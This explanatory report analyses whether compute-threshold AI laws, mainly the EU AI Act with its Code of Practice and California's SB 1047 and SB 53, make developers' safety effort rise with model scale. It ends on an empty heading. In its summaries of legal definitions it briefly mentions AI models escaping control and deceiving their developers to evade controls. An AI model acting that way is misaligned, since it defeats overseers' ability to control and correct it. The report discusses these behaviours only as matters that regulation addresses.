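# Compute-threshold AI laws and whether they make safety spending rise with model scale

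## What it means to tie safety spending to model scale

Compute-threshold laws place safety duties on developers of AI models that took more than a set amount of computation to train. The best known are the European Union's AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26. Depending on the law, a developer above the threshold may have to test its model for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft, report serious incidents or publish its safety plans.

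One hope behind these laws is that developers will spend more on safety as their models grow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes thresholds as a way to let regulators see large risks coming and to make companies invest appropriate resources in understanding those risks. Whether a threshold can increase safety spending depends on what "more" means and on what the companies would have spent anyway.

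### Training compute

Developers train a model by passing a huge amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

FLOP measures a running total of operations, like the distance on a car's odometer, but people often confuse it with a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. The higher of the two legal thresholds, 10^26, is ten times the lower, 10^25, which is easy to miss in the exponents.

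GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual reference point. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that it took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, just over the European threshold. It estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025, took 4.6×10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much. GPT-4 itself took about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

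These are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI rates its GPT-4 figure as low-precision, and when a developer discloses too little, it estimates compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. What counts as a large run also changes fast. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month.

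### Why lawmakers count operations

A law aimed at dangerous models would ideally take effect when a model is dangerous. But Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. They know how much compute the training will use much earlier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), whose study for the European Commission's research centre is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins that the model will pass a given threshold. The developer knows this because such an expensive run has to be planned, including how many chips to use and for how long.

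Compute can also be counted. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, as quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, describe it as "combining number of parameters and number of training examples into a single number". A developer can calculate that number from the model's design and the quantity of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures so that a regulator can check whether they match. Developers currently do the counting themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical check on the figures companies report.

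Compute is also linked to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm when it is misused or fails. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these three correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. In *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, EU lawmakers similarly describe compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and say that the threshold should move over time.

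Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold covers well-funded developers and leaves out universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives a figure of tens of millions of euros for a model at 10^25. Part of the difference arises because Heim and Koessler count only chip rental for the main run, at a rate they call optimistic, and leave out staff.

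Critics doubt that compute still works well as a proxy. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, and *Beyond Training* (2026) objects that the thresholds ignore the computation a model uses once it is running. Even defenders mostly want compute as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, such as whether a developer may release a model. Such a filter determines which developers have duties, but not how much they should spend on them.

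### Three claims about effort

Safety effort here means the staff, money and computing power that a developer devotes to finding and reducing severe risks from its models. The safety share is the fraction of the developer's total spending on AI development, in money or compute, that goes to this effort. People who say that safety "scales with" models may mean that effort rises in absolute terms, that the safety share holds steady or rises, or that effort keeps pace with the danger. These claims are easy to confuse, but effort can rise in absolute terms while the safety share falls sharply or the danger grows much faster.

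Suppose a developer moves from a smaller model to a larger one. Suppose also, generously, that someone could work out how much effort each model needs to keep the chance of severe harm at an agreed level.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on AI development | $1,000 million | $4,000 million |
| Safety effort | $50 million | $100 million |
| Safety share | 5% | 2.5% |
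| Effort needed to hold risk at the agreed level | $40 million | $320 million |

The developer can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety budget, even though its safety share has halved. It used to spend a little more on safety than it needed to, and it now spends less than a third of what it needs.

Economists describe this relationship with elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one percent. Safety's share of total spending holds steady only if safety effort has an elasticity of one with respect to total spending. In the example, spending quadrupled and safety effort doubled, so the elasticity is one half. At any elasticity above zero, the safety budget rises when total spending does, so a rising safety budget at a fast-growing company is very weak evidence about safety's share.

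A steady share doesn't guarantee safety either. If the developer had kept to 5 percent, it would have spent $200 million on the larger model, well short of the $320 million it needed. If the larger model had needed only $80 million of safety work, the $100 million would have been enough, even though the share fell. Someone who wants a fixed safety share is assuming that danger grows about as fast as spending, which may be true but needs an argument.

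Model scale can be measured in compute or in money, and the two grow at different rates. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Spending on training large models grows by a factor of only 2.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, because each operation keeps getting cheaper. At those rates, a developer that kept safety spending at a fixed share of training spending would see its safety spending per operation fall by about half every year. Whether that counts as keeping up with scale depends on whether the danger grows with spending or with compute.

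Nobody can fill in the last row of the table for a real developer, because, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds, no major regulatory framework has said in measurable terms what level of risk is acceptable or how anyone would verify that a system meets it. Erben and colleagues also note that a capability that is alarming at first may become less so as society builds defences, so the same model would then need less effort. Accounts and staff lists may show whether effort is rising, and perhaps whether its share is rising too. Whether effort is keeping pace with danger has to be judged indirectly, from what developers find, what they fix and what goes wrong.

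### A line or a slope

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives extra scrutiny to whoever is above it. US banking law, for example, gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. The report concedes that a threshold splits risks into two groups, even though most risks vary continuously.

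Under a step rule, a developer's duties begin at a compute threshold and then stay flat. Under a proportional rule, they grow with the size of the model or of the developer's budget. If a step rule requires $30 million of safety work from every developer above the threshold, that is 3 percent of a $1 billion total budget, 0.75 percent of a $4 billion budget, and less than 0.2 percent of a $16 billion budget. A proportional rule of 5 percent would require $50 million, $200 million and $800 million for the same budgets. The step rule raises required spending once, when the developer crosses the threshold, and each later doubling of its budget halves the required share.

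According to the European Commission, once a model passes the AI Act's compute threshold, its developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The same duties apply to a model just over the threshold and to one a hundred times larger.

Growth in compute can still raise total spending under a step rule, because more models cross the threshold. Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and under its projections a fixed threshold would either cover a large number of models or have to rise. But the extra spending comes from developers newly above the threshold. The leading developer, whose models are presumably the most worrying, faces no heavier duties than before. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the frontier, for instance at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would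 keep the number of covered models manageable, but duties above the threshold would still not increase with scale. The Commission could bring duties closer to rising continuously with compute by adding further thresholds with heavier duties, and its questions and answers mention additional thresholds as a possibility.

The same list of duties can still require different amounts of spending, because "assess and mitigate" is open-ended. A model that can find flaws in software takes more work to assess and make safe than one that cannot. Heim and Koessler have roughly this in mind. They would use compute to decide which developers must assess their models, and the findings to decide what those developers must do. If regulators enforced such a duty strictly, safety effort could track danger more closely than under any fixed percentage. Without strict enforcement, it could fall to whatever the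 developer calls adequate. The weakness of a fixed percentage is that it measures how much a company spends but not what the money buys, so a company that must spend 5 percent on safety has an incentive to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

### What the law adds

Compliance spending is what a developer spends to meet a legal duty. Officials who estimate the cost of regulations usually divide this spending into categories. A framework circulated through the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) distinguishes direct financial costs such as fees, administrative costs such as paperwork, and substantive costs, which come from changing what the business does. The OECD's 2014 guidance for governments concentrates on substantive costs.

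Even the costs that officials count as substantive are inputs, which may or may not make anyone safer. Substantive risk reduction is a change in training, security, safeguards or release decisions that makes severe harm less likely. A developer reduces risk when it delays a release because a test went badly, but not merely by paying lawyers to write a 60-page safety policy for compliance. Testing falls between compliance and risk reduction, and even a highly technical evaluation is closer to paperwork if it could never change a decision.

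Documents can still help indirectly. Bommasani and colleagues argue that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and governments hold developers to account, though they also worry about "transparency washing", where disclosure takes the place of progress. Readers can tell accountability from transparency washing by looking for a decision that would have been different without the document.

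A mandate is binding when the legal minimum is higher than what the developer would have done without the law. Under the $30 million rule, a developer that already does $100 million of the required work can carry on as before, while one that does $10 million has to spend another $20 million. Real laws contain several duties, and a developer may already meet some of them but not others. If a company already tests its models heavily but has never written up the results for a regulator, the law will make it write more without changing its testing. Most of the new money will then go into documents, even though the company takes safety seriously.

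Measuring a law's effect on safety spending requires a counterfactual, a judgement about what would have happened without the law. The EPA (2017), the US environmental regulator, tells its analysts to measure a rule against "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation", and adds that the economy would keep changing without the rule. In the table above, safety effort rose from $50 million to $100 million. If a law came into force between the two models, a before-and-after comparison would put its effect at $50 million. But if the developer would have spent $95 million on the second model anyway, the law's effect is $5 million.

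There is some reason to think that the "anyway" figure, what companies would spend on safety without the law, is large. Belfield observes that a frontier training run already involves a lot of planning and internal checks, including risk assessment, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little work. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about disclosure, since companies already produce most of the information for their own use. Both intend this as reassurance that regulation will be cheap, but if a duty is cheap because companies already do the work, it also does little to change what they do. Neither measured what companies spend, and both mainly have the leading developers in mind. A newcomer with no safety team might have much more to do.

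What developers would spend on safety without a law is also harder to estimate than the arithmetic suggests. Companies may have built up their safety teams partly because they expected laws, in which case the law caused some of the "voluntary" effort. A minimum that adds nothing today could matter a lot when competition tempts a developer to cut back. A law can also shift effort, for example by moving researchers from finding flaws to filling in reports, so that compliance spending rises while total safety effort stays the same. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, praises the US Department of Transportation for testing a 2011 proposal on electronic recorders in commercial vehicles against three baselines. Outsiders know so little about what happens inside AI developers that relying confidently on a single baseline would be hard to defend.

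Do these laws force developers to put more effort into safety as frontier models grow? And does the money developers spend on complying reduce risk, or does it mainly produce documents? Legal texts, measurements of training compute, economic models and studies of other threshold laws help mostly with the first question. Developers' published safety documents, and the incidents and enforcement of 2026, help mostly with the second. Cost estimates and developers' own accounts of their spending help with both, because they are the closest available thing to a baseline.

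## What the EU AI Act requires as models grow

The EU AI Act does not set an amount that developers must spend on safety, and its duties are the same for every model above 10^25 FLOP. It can therefore make safety effort rise with scale only through the open-ended terms in those duties, such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art".

### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly any company that develops a model able to do many tasks and offers it in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, these providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers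 of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. Nearly all of this is paperwork, and a large model needs about as much of it as a small one. Providers of open-source models can skip the technical documentation and the information for product builders unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, they must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't specify how much money, staff or compute providers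 must devote to any of these duties.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

### Who ends up in the upper tier

The legal test for the upper tier is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", not how much compute its training used. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A provider that disagrees then has to argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier.

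A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers usually know whether a model will cross the threshold before the main training run begins, so the notification can come before there is a finished model to test.

Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. Because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models while the presumption stays at 10^25, a provider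 whose model is just over the threshold should find it easier to argue that its model has fallen behind as the best models improve.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute among the criteria. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. Designation helps with a small model that turns out to be dangerous but doesn't affect a large model already in the tier.

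Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief for the Berlin think tank interface, reports that the upper tier was meant to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time, but that about 33 models are already above the threshold. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because one provider can have several models.

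Developers also can't avoid the upper tier by keeping a model in-house. According to the European Commission, a provider that builds a model into its own system for purely internal processes sometimes doesn't count as having placed it on the market, but this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 gives developers little practical guidance, but they may rely on a code of practice until formal European standards exist. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, ran an eleven-month drafting process with more than 1,000 participants, and independent experts wrote the text. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments and covers only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code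 is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A signatory first writes a safety framework describing how it will assess and manage systemic risks. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, and review it at least once a year. The framework also sets when the signatory will run quick checks on a model, including during training. The signatory may schedule these checks by training compute. If it ran one every 10^25 FLOP, it would run ten on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and a hundred on one trained with 10^27. It could instead choose to run one check a month.

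Next, the developer identifies the risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each harm could happen.

For each risk, the developer then gathers outside information, evaluates the model, works out how it could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The evaluations must draw out at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could. For the estimates, a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

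The developer must decide whether the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead. For the compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must also explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable and add a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment. The Code lets each developer define how much risk is acceptable.

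Safety mitigations include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and initially limiting access to vetted users. They must withstand attempts to break them. For security, the developer names the attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum, these include insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This budget is one of the few figures in the chapter that bear on cost, but it doesn't specify how much the developer must spend. The developer must also take the model's capabilities into account and may phase in security measures as those capabilities increase.

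Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it closely resembles one that already counts as safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the latter case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer records the results in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time of release. It must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

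After release, the developer has to monitor the model and report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. These deadlines depend on the harm and are the same for models of every size.

### Staff, money and compute

Measure 8.2 is the closest the Code comes to a rule on safety budgets. It requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, access to information and computing power, and they must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The measure sets no minimum amount or share of development spending, and it does not tie resources to training compute.

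Under Appendix 3.4, members of model evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, shown by qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. The teams need enough compute for long test runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as adequate staff and engineering support. Engineering support matters because software bugs can make a dangerous model look harmless. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most risks and evaluation methods.

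| Passage in the Code | What the developer must provide | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 8.2 | Staff, money, information and compute for those responsible for systemic risk | None ("appropriate" to the risks) |
| Appendix 3.4, on time | Time to design, run and analyse evaluations | At least 20 business days, given as an example |
| Appendix 3.4, on budgets | Compute, staff and engineering support for evaluation teams | None ("adequate") |
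| Appendix 3.5 | Access, information, time and other resources for outside evaluators | None beyond Appendix 3.4 |
| Measure 3.5 | Free access to the model for outside evaluators after release | None (an "adequate number" of evaluators) |
| Commitment 9 | Resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents | None ("appropriate" to the severity and the model's involvement) |
| Measure 7.3 | A description, in the Model Report, of the resources that evaluation teams received | None |

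The 20 days are the only resource amount in these passages, and they don't increase with scale. A developer could give a 10^25 FLOP model and a 10^27 FLOP model the same 20 days. It could also assign three people or sixty to the work, as long as it could defend the number as adequate.

Some costs will rise anyway, because larger models are more expensive to run. Suppose a developer uses a hundred times more training compute by making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times more data. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, the same set of tests now takes about ten times as much compute. The elasticity of testing compute, as used in the previous section, is therefore one half, and testing compute falls by 90% relative to training compute. To keep that ratio steady, the developer would have to run ten times as many tests or make each one ten times longer.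 Appendix 3.4 does not require this, although a more capable model may well need longer tests.

Measure 7.3 calls for developers to describe their evaluation resources in their Model Reports, but it doesn't specify figures. If developers do this in every report, the AI Office will be able to compare one model with the next and see whether the effort is growing. Outsiders may never see that comparison, because developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the summaries need not cover resources.

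### How the duties respond to size

The duties differ in what makes the work grow, and several fit more than one row of this table.

| What the effort depends on | Main duties | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each developer | Writing a framework, assigning responsibility for risk, copyright policy, EU representative | Mostly once, on entering the tier |
| Number of models | Notification, documentation, risk assessment before release, Model Reports | With each new model |
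| State of the art | Evaluations, drawing out a model's full abilities, risk modelling | When methods improve |
| Risk found | Safeguards, security measures, depth of assessment, incident work | When tests or incidents reveal more danger |
| Developer's own choices | Risk tiers, safety margins, timing of checks, budgets | When the developer decides |

Because the duties apply to each model, a developer can owe fewer assessments by putting its compute into fewer, larger models. A developer that trains four models of 3×10^25 FLOP generally owes four assessments. If it puts the same compute into one model of 1.2×10^26 FLOP, it owes one, even though that model is probably more dangerous than any of the four.

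Duties to follow the state of the art can become more demanding without a change in the law. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. If one laboratory develops a better test for deception, others may have to adopt it. This could gradually raise standards for the methods developers use, but it doesn't set how much they have to use them. The drafters also treat a cheaper way of reaching the same level of safety as an advance in the state of the art. A developer could then reduce its effort and still comply fully, which would be good if the cheaper method works.

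Duties that depend on the risk found come closest to making safety effort rise with danger. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can find serious software flaws that its predecessor missed. If the developer's framework places this ability in a higher risk tier, the developer may have to build new safeguards or delay the release, whatever the cost. If the threshold for that tier were slightly higher, the same result might require nothing new. How steeply effort rises therefore depends a lot on where the developer sets its tiers.

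Developers must still justify their criteria to the AI Office, which has access to the unredacted framework. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating the risk. A developer that gave two people a week to test its most capable model for all four compulsory risks would struggle to meet that definition. A company with a respectable team that is still too small for the danger would be a harder case, because there is no benchmark for what is enough and the Commission would have to win an argument about expert judgement.

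Soder and Prović also point out that the framework requirement mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, though the Code is more specific, for example about defining risk thresholds in advance. For those companies, this requirement may have meant rewriting existing policies more than doing new safety work. The requirement to give outside evaluators free access after release, for instance to versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, seems more likely to make developers do something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

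### Clauses that reduce the work

The Code sets lighter requirements for what it calls "similarly safe or safer" models. The developer compares a new model with a reference model, risk by risk. The new model qualifies on a risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

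This relief depends on capability, so a model trained with far more compute could still qualify if it turned out no more capable. A new frontier model usually won't qualify, at least for risks tied to the capabilities that have improved. The clause therefore concentrates effort on the most capable models, which serves the goal of making safety effort rise with danger.

It also has two weak points. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. And on a literal reading, each new model could serve as the reference for the next. The developer would have to claim at every step that the risk had not materially increased, but after enough minor improvements, it might have materially increased across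 the series as a whole.

The security commitment has its own exemption for models less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Protecting a weaker model from theft would achieve little when a thief could download a stronger one. As open models improve, the commitment covers fewer closed models.

Other clauses let developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the risks, and cover several models in one report if the models' assessments only make sense together. A company that releases many variants of one model will therefore do much less work on each variant than on the original.

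Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger companies that the EU calls small mid-caps, may put less detail in their Model Reports. They can also make one board member, rather than a committee, responsible for overseeing risk, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. These allowances depend on the size of the firm, so a small company that trained a very large model on rented chips could still use them.

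### Signatories and changes in 2026

OpenAI and Mistral were early supporters of the Code, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the resource clauses. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta and any other provider that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying, and Soder and Prović expect such providers to face closer scrutiny. But Measure 8.2 and the 20-day example come from the Code, so a company outside it only has to meet the Act's more general wording.

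In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which labels new and amended passages and shows none in Articles 51, 52 or 53. The regulation's opening recitals deal mainly with high-risk AI systems such as safety components in products, with AI training for staff, and with a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. One recital calls for extending the Act's existing relief for small firms to small mid-caps, which the Code had already done for its own commitments. None of these recitals adds to or lightens the four duties in Article 55.

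### The fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Under the European Union's rules for these proceedings, the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

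The maximum fine rises with the provider's turnover, regardless of the model's size. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whether the breach concerned a model of 10^25 FLOP or one of 10^27. If larger models bring in more revenue, the maximum will rise with them. But a company with a turnover of €200 billion, mostly from advertising, could be fined up to €6 billion over a fairly small model, while a specialist laboratory with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million over the largest model in the world.

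## What the US state laws require as models grow

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law covering developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The laws mainly require documents: a safety framework, a report on each new model and notice of serious incidents. None sets a minimum amount of safety work for models of any size. An earlier California bill came closer to tying obligations to scale by setting penalties as a share of training cost.

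### SB 1047 and penalties that grow with the model

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model above the threshold and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

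California's legislature went much further in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to use more than 1.4×10^26 before the bill applied, and more than 2.8×10^26 if the price per operation then halved. The cost test would therefore have worked like a compute threshold that rises automatically as computing gets cheaper, regardless of how dangerous the models are.

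The bill would have required developers of covered models to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability in place before training began. It would also have required yearly audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, which compares the bill with its successor.

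Suppose a duty costs $20 million to carry out. A developer whose model took $100 million of compute would have risked at most $10 million by ignoring the duty once, so a cynical developer might have ignored it. With a $1 billion model, it would have risked up to $100 million, and complying would have been much cheaper. The maximum penalty has an elasticity of one with respect to compute cost, so it stays the same share of that cost as models grow.

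But a larger penalty only strengthens the incentive to do what the law already requires. Once the expected penalty exceeds the $20 million cost of compliance, raising it further gives the developer no reason to spend $40 million. SB 1047 would have made potential penalties rise with scale, but safety effort would have risen only as far as the bill's duties became more demanding.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This objection to using scale as a filter applies equally to the law he signed a year later.

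### SB 53: two tiers of documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run intended to pass that figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold after the original run has ended. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

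The heavier duties therefore depend on revenue. A start-up with billions in investment and $400 million in revenue could train a 10^27 FLOP model and stay in the lower tier, while a company with $800 million in revenue would enter the upper tier with a model trained using a tenth of the compute.

Outsiders can only estimate training compute, so it isn't obvious which developers the law covers. CSIS used Epoch AI's data in May 2026 and counted only three models above 10^26 operations, all from OpenAI and xAI. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expects a federal draft aimed at the same group to cover Anthropic, Google and Meta as well.

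| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | With each new or substantially modified model |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | With each new or substantially modified model |
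| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous channel | At all times |

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

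In California, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) as such only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. California also requires a developer to report, even before any harm occurs, a model that deceives the developer to evade the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

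### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

SB 53 sets no minimum safety budget, number of safety staff, amount of testing compute or number of tests. It also has no equivalent to the EU Code's requirement that signatories give their risk teams "appropriate" resources. The closest language is in its opening findings, where the California Legislature states that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but none of the duties that follow requires proportional care.

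The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators, securing unreleased models and managing risk from internal use. A developer that uses outside evaluators for every model and one that hardly uses them can both describe their approach. Read literally, the law would allow a thin framework as long as it covered all ten subjects and the developer followed it.

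Safety effort could rise with a model's abilities because California requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promises four weeks of outside testing for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The promise doesn't apply to a weak model, but once a later model reaches that level, the developer must have the testing done, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The law makes a voluntary promise enforceable, so the required effort rises at the ability levels the developer chose.

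The developer can also change the promise without anyone's permission, though it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so a cautious lawyer might replace "four weeks of outside testing" with "outside testing where appropriate".

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 1 percent of the compute cost of a $100 million model and 0.1 percent for a $1 billion model. In the earlier example, ignoring the $20 million duty would now be cheaper than complying for both models, if a court counted one violation and the developer cared only about the fine. But a court might count more than one, because SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, and a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could cost a company far more than $1 million in lost customers.

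Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise. A safety employee who learns that managers have skipped the promised tests can tell the Attorney General, and the company is barred from retaliating. The company must also explain these rights to the employees they cover. Complying costs little, and the cost doesn't rise with model size.

Developers that already publish detailed safety reports have little to add. They can put the required information in a system card, the document many companies release with a new model. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish frameworks, and complained only that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

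### Reviewing the definitions from 2027

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider thresholds used elsewhere and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. It should also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. The current definitions are weak in this respect.

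The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass into law. An earlier draft let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A new threshold would change who has duties but not how much they must do.

### New York, Illinois and the audit bills

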